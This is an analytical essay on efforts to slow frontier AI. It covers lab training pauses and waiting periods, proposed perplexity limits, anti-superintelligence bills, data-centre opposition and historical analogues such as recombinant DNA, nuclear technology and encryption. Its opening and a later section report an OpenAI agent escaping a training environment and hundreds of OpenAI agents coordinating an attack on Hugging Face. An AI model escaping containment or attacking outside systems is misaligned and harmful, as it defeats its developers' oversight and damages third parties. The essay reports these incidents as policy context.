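OpenAI acted first, pausing its training after its agents' attacks. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that it covered only parts of the company's frontier development. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models and said that this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin.

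These pauses were responses to failures at OpenAI, so they are weak evidence that companies would slow down before something goes wrong. OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level in its safety policy, but whether a model has reached that level can be disputed. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July incident may have crossed that threshold, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had when Nolan wrote about it.

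Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. In the second essay, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was prepared to delay it further.

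Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests that a legal version of the rule set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the best available estimate of what these measures achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has built a model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it. His figures are the medians of wide distributions.

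| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

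The six-week delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and use the chips that would have trained the new model for experiments or post-training. When the training run begins in January, it can use better methods than it would have in November. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even a week would be small.

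A waiting period is more effective because it slows the feedback loop. Each new model starts helping with the next one a little later, and these small delays add up over several generations. But the estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that it stays in place throughout, and if rivals don't wait, one of them may reach the milestones first.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a company's lead, so the delay may hurt Anthropic a good deal, but it hardly changes when anyone first develops a dangerous capability. This is close to what the game predicts for a company that slows down alone. OpenAI's two-week pause can't have delayed its models by much more than two weeks, and probably delayed them by less, because other work continued. The companies'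 actions in 2026 therefore probably delayed dangerous capabilities by days, or at most a few weeks.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company may have just finished pretraining a group of models and planned to spend the following weeks on post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The METR staff at Anthropic are well placed to settle this if they can see the training schedule from before the decision and are free to publish what they find.

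### Limits based on perplexity

A delay of one run ends on a set date, even if the developer hasn't solved the problem that prompted it. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits that would last until the safeguards are ready. Pachocki (2026) suggested a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on it eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

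Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models score lower. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other training methods mainly put it to use. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

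Altman and Brockman want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They argue that companies need shared rules to keep cautious ones from falling behind, which is the problem in the two-company game. But their proposal leaves out the checker and penalty that solve this problem when fear alone does not.

OpenAI supported the proposal with data that companies usually keep secret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's scores for 13 models, all measured on the same material from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If companies set the first limit 0.1 below the score of today's best model, they would reach it in less than eight months at the new pace, compared with more than four years at the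 old one, so they would have to agree on the details quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test material.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights two problems from the reply. A limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. The limit would also miss gains like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which have roughly the same loss. Comparisons between companies are also difficult because, as Mowshowitz points out, a loss score depends on the training data and on how the model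 divides text into pieces.

Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the capabilities of open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity that everyone obeyed could at most about halve the speed of progress, so a capability that was two years away would take nearly four. The real effect might be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into post-training once pretraining could no longer help them. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result carries over to closed models at all.

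Even so, a cap that slowed progress by only a quarter would delay that capability by eight months, far longer than any of the voluntary delays. The measure's flaws matter less at this stage than the lack of an agreement to use it. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would not require judging how capable or safe a model is.

### Reasons to doubt the companies

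Antitrust law would remain an obstacle even if every company were sincere. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay better products could look like one. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The state legislators' call for a jointly negotiated framework does not mention this problem. Pachocki's version may carry less risk, since each company would adopt the limits individually, but a court could still find that the companies had an understanding. A company can also use the law as an excuse, and one way to check is to see whether it has sought permission to coordinate.

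Amodei may also have had a financial motive. The Decoder noted that Anthropic filed a draft for its share sale in early June, around the time of an earlier policy essay by Amodei. His second essay on pacing came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful can also advertise the product, and critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters figures showing that Anthropic's shares dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect either measure to cost much. But one morning's trading can't show why he announced them, and he had been warning about these risks for years.

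A company's lobbying may be a better test of its motives than its essays. Alex Bores, one of the New York legislators behind the pacing framework, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious AI incidents.

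Anthropic's record is the most direct evidence on how long a promise to slow down lasts. The company had committed to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would delay development in some dangerous situations, but only while it leads its rivals. This is what we would expect from the two-company game, in which only a company with a lead can wait without falling behind.

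That decision drew criticism in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They probably don't all want the same remedy. But the contradiction they describe is real, and Amodei's defence of it depends on the claim that a careful company at the front makes everyone else more careful.

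The 14-day wait raises the same doubt as the old pause commitments. Anthropic calls it an experiment, so it can end the wait without breaking a promise, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to overtake it. A law that imposed the wait on every US frontier company would reduce that temptation, at least when the rival is American, which is why Amodei is now asking Congress for one.

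## Judging whether public opposition can produce binding limits

If companies won't slow down for long by themselves, voters may be able to make them, but only if six things happen in turn. People have to be worried, organise around a specific demand and convince politicians that ignoring it will lose them votes. Then a government has to turn the demand into law and enforce it, and the law has to delay frontier models.

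In the United States, campaigners against superintelligence target frontier models directly but have not got a law passed. Opponents of data centres have won dozens of local votes, some for outright bans. But they mostly want to protect their water, land and electricity bills, and their victories may not delay AI by much.

### Letters and bills against superintelligence

The open letter of 2023 asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No major developer paused and no government stepped in, and the signers had no way to penalize companies that ignored them. Musk, who had signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

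The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement did not explain how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus motivates people to work out the details.

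Later events give Alexander some support. A March draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement as reasons to act. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

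The bill followed on September 23, with endorsements from several employees of AI companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump, who could veto it, had resisted calls for more oversight. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quoted Sanders telling Semafor that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". With the midterm elections less than six weeks away, the remark suggests that most candidates were not yet treating superintelligence as an issue that could win or lose them votes.

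ControlAI, a campaign group run by Andrea Miotti, lobbies legislators directly. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that both countries had bills to ban superintelligence by September 2026. Such lobbying can produce a bill without a mass movement, but a legislator who signs a statement has not yet had to vote against party leaders or a large employer.

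### What people agreed to in the polls

Polls leave little doubt that many people are worried about AI, but it is much harder to tell what they want, because each poll asked about a different policy.

| Who answered | What they supported or opposed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, October 2025 | Not creating superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable | About 2 in 3 |
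| Ohioans, October 2026 | A temporary ban on building new data centres | 71% |
| Americans, 2026 | Opposed an AI data centre in their own community | 59% |

The superintelligence poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement surveyed 2,000 adults, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the wording matters more than the sampling. The poll's phrase "at least until" groups people who never want superintelligence with people who would accept it after good safety tests. Both groups can support a conditional prohibition, but they would disagree about when to lift it.

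The Ohio figure comes from a Bowling Green State University poll cited in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Someone who supports a temporary ban because of rising electricity prices may want construction to resume once the developer pays for the power lines. The national figure, from TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026), is even weaker evidence of support for restricting AI, because a person can oppose a data centre nearby but be happy for it to be built in another state.

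People can also agree with a pollster without changing how they vote. Politicians need to know how many people would change their vote over the issue, and the midterms offer some evidence. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa campaigned heavily against data centres and beat the incumbent governor, Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and took his seat. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) describes the midterms as "ruled by data center ballot measures". But an analysis by the Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centres had a mixed effect on how rural counties voted. Candidates clearly thought the issue would help them, but nobody has shown that it decided either race. Neither result shows how many voters would choose a candidate for opposing superintelligence.

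### Restrictions on data centres

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They backed restrictions in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them altogether. Illinois had seven, but some of those were non-binding advisory questions.

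A large organised movement supports these votes. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs, identified 843 opposition groups spread across every state except Hawaii. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

States have begun to act too. Maine's legislators approved a statewide moratorium on data centres earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the country's first by executive order. It halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects. It will last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). At the time, projects needing a combined total of more than 12 gigawatts were waiting for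 grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), though not all of them were data centres.

Texas followed in August, when Governor Abbott paused new data centres (Industrial Info Resources, *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers*). Hinojosa had demanded a moratorium in July, so electoral pressure probably played a part.

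Enforcement is the easy step in limiting data centres. A large one needs land, a building permit and a grid connection, and local officials or utilities can refuse any of them. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover software and research inside companies, which are much harder to inspect.

### How much planned capacity the opposition has stopped

Three organisations track the projects that local opposition affects, and their figures differ widely. The news site Heatmap and the climate company Relae count cancellations. Data Center Watch also counts delays, which partly explains its higher project numbers in *Q1 2026* (2026).

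| Tracker | Period | Projects affected | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | 20 cancelled | $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 cancelled | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Number not published | $130 billion |

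Heatmap's estimate of the investment cancelled in the third quarter is twice Relae's. In *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), Heatmap acknowledges that its figures are larger than other estimates but considers them an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Both trackers show cancellations rising. Relae's count of cancelled projects rose from seven to 16 in a year, and Heatmap's third-quarter figure exceeds the value of everything cancelled in 2025. Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew five.

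Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion of US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's total of $260 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is roughly 9% of that.

The cancelled share is smaller when measured in electricity. Projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and those cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 would have used at least 3.5, according to Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026). Together, that is about 3% of the 241 gigawatts that the research firm Wood Mackenzie counted in the US pipeline at the end of 2025, as reported by CIO Dive. These figures exclude the surge in cancellations later in 2026, so the true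 share is probably between 3% and 9%.

The effect of public opposition may well grow. Heatmap finds that about $1 trillion of investment now faces sustained or meaningful opposition, and that about half of the projects that met a local backlash this year were cancelled. If that rate holds, developers will lose another $500 billion, a sixth of the $3 trillion. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) estimates that 46 to 70 gigawatts of planned capacity in seven states, or 19% to 29% of the pipeline, could be delayed past 2030 or cancelled, with more than half of it in Texas. Compute Forecast sells advice to the industry and has some interest in making the risk look large, but its estimate is not far from the share implied by Heatmap's data.

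### Whether developers build elsewhere

A cancelled project doesn't necessarily reduce the country's computing capacity, since the developer may build in the next county. The pipeline also contains far more projects than developers are likely to finish. BloombergNEF forecast that US data centres would need 106 gigawatts by 2035, less than half the capacity Wood Mackenzie found in the pipeline. Even if opponents stopped a quarter of that capacity, 181 gigawatts would remain.

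That forecast may be too low. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* (2026) cites figures from the property firm JLL showing that tenants in North America took up a record 25 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. The same figures show that national capacity kept growing fast while the opposition spread. But only 1% of capacity was vacant, so a company that loses a site can't simply rent space in an existing building.

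Delays unrelated to protest are also common. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and an industry source told CIO Dive that power and electrical equipment was still the main cause of construction delays. If a transformer shortage would have held up a project until 2029 anyway, a one-year moratorium in 2026 may not delay it further.

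Developers find it harder to relocate as restrictions spread from towns to states. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that Texas alone accounts for a quarter of the planned AI build-out. Developers could then go abroad, and Compute Forecast suggests India for backup capacity and for running finished models. For now, though, developers probably replace much of what they lose by moving elsewhere in the United States, and projects already under construction are fairly safe. Most of any reduction would therefore come late in the decade.

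### The resulting delay to frontier models

Suppose that developers replace none of the lost capacity, and that a share s of the computing power available for frontier training disappears. With the growth factors c for compute and a for algorithms from the calculation of computing limits, the delay is:

delay = −ln(1 − s) / (ln c + ln a)

If c is 2.5, the recent growth in chip sales, and a is 6, a 9% loss delays a given capability by less than two weeks, and a 25% loss delays it by between five and six weeks. The delays are short because effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so developers soon make up the loss.

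The loss would also slow research. By Greenblatt's equation, a quarter less research compute slows algorithmic progress by about 12% if research labour stays the same. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would then arrive about four months late. This is a generous estimate of what the data-centre movement could achieve on its present course, because it assumes no relocation and no attempt by companies to protect their frontier work. A developer short of chips could raise prices for customers and keep its largest training runs at full size.

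Even a few weeks would match or exceed what the companies' voluntary measures achieved in 2026. A strict national moratorium could do more, because it would cut the growth rate instead of removing a share once. Sanders has proposed one that would last until Congress passes AI legislation (Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*), and some leading House Democrats also called for one in November. Under a moratorium, existing data centres would keep running and methods would keep improving.

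### Money against restriction

The best-known political group opposing strict AI rules is Leading the Future, which has about $100 million. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that it mainly represents OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He quotes a Politico profile that describes the group's aim as reshaping the politics of AI and marginalising AI sceptics. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleges that the group funded AcutusWire, a fake news site run by bots. The group's leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, see themselves as underdogs against a network of nonprofits, political committees, media outlets and technology executives.

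Opponents of restriction could spend much more than the group's $100 million. The largest technology companies expect to invest over $800 billion in data centres and AI this year, about 8,000 times as much, and a small delay to that investment could cost them more than any election campaign.

Still, the industry's spending did not prevent its defeats in November. Spending probably works best on questions that few voters follow, such as the wording of a federal safety bill, where legislators hear from lobbyists every week and rarely from constituents. A proposed data centre is different because the neighbours know where it will be built and can turn out in large numbers when the council votes. Campaigners against superintelligence are in a weaker position because the harm they fear is national or global, and a town council has no power to block it.

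### What a shock can change

People who put their hopes in a mass movement often expect a disaster or near-disaster to change what politicians will consider. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents partly tested this expectation. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages over a week, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

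The attack changed what politicians proposed more than it changed the law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and Lieu cited the attack as a reason. Sanders quoted the agents' messages when he announced his proposed ban. Within three months of the attack, a demand previously made in open letters had become a bill. But Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

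Moore and Ogbunu, two professors at the Santa Fe Institute, argue in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* that nobody can prevent billions of people from using a widely available technology that makes their lives easier or more entertaining. They compare refusing to use AI to abstinence-only sex education and want the public to demand ownership and control of AI instead. This is a good argument against asking people to give up the tools they have, but it is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because nobody uses superintelligence yet and people could keep today's models under such a ban.

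Rivalry with China limits how far even sympathetic politicians will go. Senator Mark Warner, who opposes racing ahead with no guardrails, told a reporter that America "does need to win the AI race". A legislator who believes this can support safety tests but will hesitate over a ban that binds only American companies. Some people who fear an AI takeover also oppose a pause now. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to Sanders by asking "Pause to do what?" and said he would support a pause that had a clear safety purpose.

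The movement against data centres has the votes that the campaign against superintelligence lacks, so an alliance would help the campaign. There are signs of one. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has a petition for the superintelligence ban (*Congress*), and *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) includes a photograph of an October protest in New York against both AI and data centres. But Mowshowitz thinks people oppose data centres almost entirely for the wrong reasons, and quotes the complaint that protesters talk about water and farms and almost never about AI killing everyone.

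If he is right, developers could win over many of these people without slowing AI, by paying for power lines, using less water and sharing the profits with the town. Such concessions don't always work. The developers of Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt data centre in Florida, promised their own water facilities and buildings out of sight of the road. They still lost a key planning vote and withdrew in February, after the governor proposed AI regulation.

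Texas will be a larger test of this. Hinojosa has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes "real protections". Her conditions include skilled union labour and an end to secrecy agreements, both of which developers can meet while still training larger models.

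## Comparing AI with technologies that were banned, delayed or released

Local opposition has cancelled some data centres, but it hasn't stopped anyone from building a frontier model. Governments and scientists have held back other technologies more firmly, and both sides of the AI debate cite the examples that suit them. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) points to the printing press, which Catholic monarchs failed to contain, and British machine designs that smugglers took abroad. Grace points to human cloning, nuclear power and medical research that went slowly or not at all.

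AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is designed to collect only cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology out of concern for harm to others, so it shows that restraint is possible but not how often it fails. A fairer method is to decide first which features should make a technology easy to control, and then compare those predictions with what happened.

### Six features to check

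- Can outsiders see the activity? A nuclear reactor is hard to hide, but a program on a laptop is easy to hide.
- Do its inputs come from few suppliers? If so, a government has only a few companies to watch.
- How much would companies or armies gain from it? The more they gain, the harder they will try to get around a rule.
- Is the harm plain? People accept a restriction more readily after an accident than after a theoretical warning.
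- Are there substitutes? Giving up a technology costs less when something else does nearly the same job.
- Can people copy it for free? One leak is then enough to spread it everywhere.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on a similar set of features. It concludes that knowledge and software are far harder to govern than physical things.

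### Genes and crops

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared they would create a germ that caused cancer. On July 26, 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to stop experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or put genes from animal viruses into them. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

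The pause in recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched four levels of containment to four levels of risk. At the lowest level, scientists wore lab coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. They postponed a few experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins.

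Commercial interest put the rules under strain. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976, but they did not bind privately funded research. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach and kept working with the bacteria for weeks before destroying them. The biotechnology company Genentech legally avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, since the guidelines targeted natural animal DNA. It had bacteria making insulin by September 1978, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines later that year.

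Editing the DNA of human embryos makes changes that later generations can inherit. It is a harder case for voluntary restraint because the disagreement is about ethics as well as safety. Scientists called for a moratorium soon after the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 made such editing practical in 2013. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. When scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues disagreed. But the breach didn't start a race, since parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

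Genetically modified (GM) crops met resistance in Europe after several food scares unrelated to genetic modification, including mad cow disease. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. The World Trade Organization later ruled that this delay had broken trade rules, but European farmers still planted GM crops on very little land. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban GM crops that the EU has approved as safe, and most have done so. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soybeans to feed its animals. The restrictions kept GM crops out of most European fields but did not stop their development elsewhere.

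### Reactors and bombs

Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and then closed its reactors. Germany decided to close its own after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut down the last three in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules there raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity had made reactors cheaper by a constant fraction. When construction slowed, though France kept building, engineers had fewer chances to learn, so a limit on using the technology also held back its development.

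*The Enemies of Progress*, an essay against restricting AI, calls US nuclear power rules a de facto ban that lasted 50 years and warns that AI could suffer the same fate. Calling the rules a ban is an exaggeration, since two new reactors in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024. The argument also conflicts with the view that restriction is futile, because it assumes regulation can stop a valuable technology.

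Nuclear weapons offered a much larger military advantage. The United States tried to keep the technology to itself, and in 1946 it banned sharing even information about industrial uses. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Governments responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and with inspections and export controls that focused on uranium and plutonium, which are easier to track than knowledge. Dozens of countries could have built a bomb, but only ten have done so, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

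The system always had gaps. As RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out, governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The system also did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb, and the American and Soviet arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads.

### Encryption

Before the 1970s, strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments. *Restricting dangerous research* traces the end of the US government's near-monopoly on the best civilian methods to the RSA algorithm, published in 1978. The National Security Agency had tried and failed to stop public funding for encryption research. In 1979, it began talking to academics instead, and they agreed on a limited security review of new papers.

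That agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, so US companies sold weaker versions abroad and lost customers to foreign rivals. Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to recreate the software. Court cases over free speech also weakened the controls, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of them.

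Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But determined users, including those the government worried about most, could still get it. Because of the controls, engineers also built weak export versions into common standards, and attackers could still exploit that weakness in 2015.

### Scoring the cases

In the table, "yes" always means that a feature makes control easier. Each "yes" counts as one point and each "partly" as half a point.

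| Case | Easy to see? | Few suppliers? | Small gain? | Plain harm? | Substitutes? | Costly to copy? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | 2 | Seven-month pause, then rules that soon loosened |
| Embryo editing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Rare, with a serious breach in 2018 |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | 4 | Little planted since 1998 |
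| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 5 | Slowed or ended in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3.5 | Ten countries built them |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | Controls collapsed by 2000 |

Restrictions lasted longer where the score was higher. This is modest evidence, because there are only six cases, the equal weights are arbitrary, and it is easy to score a feature to fit a known result. The recombinant DNA pause also had the advantage, not included in the table, of a field so small that most of its leaders knew each other.

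AI needs three rows, because a rule can apply to the chips, to the training run or to the finished model.

| Target | Easy to see? | Few suppliers? | Small gain? | Plain harm? | Substitutes? | Costly to copy? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2.5 |
| Large training runs | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | 3 |
| Released weights | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | 0.5 |

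Large training runs match nuclear weapons on five of the six features, and released weights match encryption on five. Training runs still score at least 1.5 points higher than released weights when any one column is dropped. A rule on large training runs therefore has a reasonable precedent, but a rule to recall published weights has a bad one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The score for training runs will fall as methods improve. Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computing power that a given capability requires, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. As a training run needs less computing power, more companies can afford it and inspectors find it harder to detect. A run that can be controlled like a uranium enrichment plant today could be as hard to control as encryption software within a decade. Vermeer warns that control may become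 impossible if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

Even a large training run is only partly visible. Anyone can see a data centre, but AI Impacts notes that one training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The trained model is also a file, and if someone steals or publishes it, a rule on training no longer limits who has that capability, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

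Nuclear control is also a precedent for limiting how many countries have a technology, which is a different aim from halting the leaders. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread. Innovation requires capital, skilled people and stable laws, which few countries have, while anyone copying it starts with a working design. That supports acting before anyone trains a dangerous model. But the United States and China both have all three, so a halt would still need both to take part. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

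The acceptable failure rate may also be different for AI. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves its risk. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controls that let ten countries build one would be a failure.

### The claim that AI is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues believe that no restriction can change where technology ends up. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They first cite inventions that several people made independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876, and an American and a Frenchman discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish also developed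 irrigation, money and standing armies without any contact with each other. Barnett and colleagues infer that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever anyone wants.

They explain the apparent exceptions by the features of each technology. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Human cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, so the lack of clones after one generation proves little. They say attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

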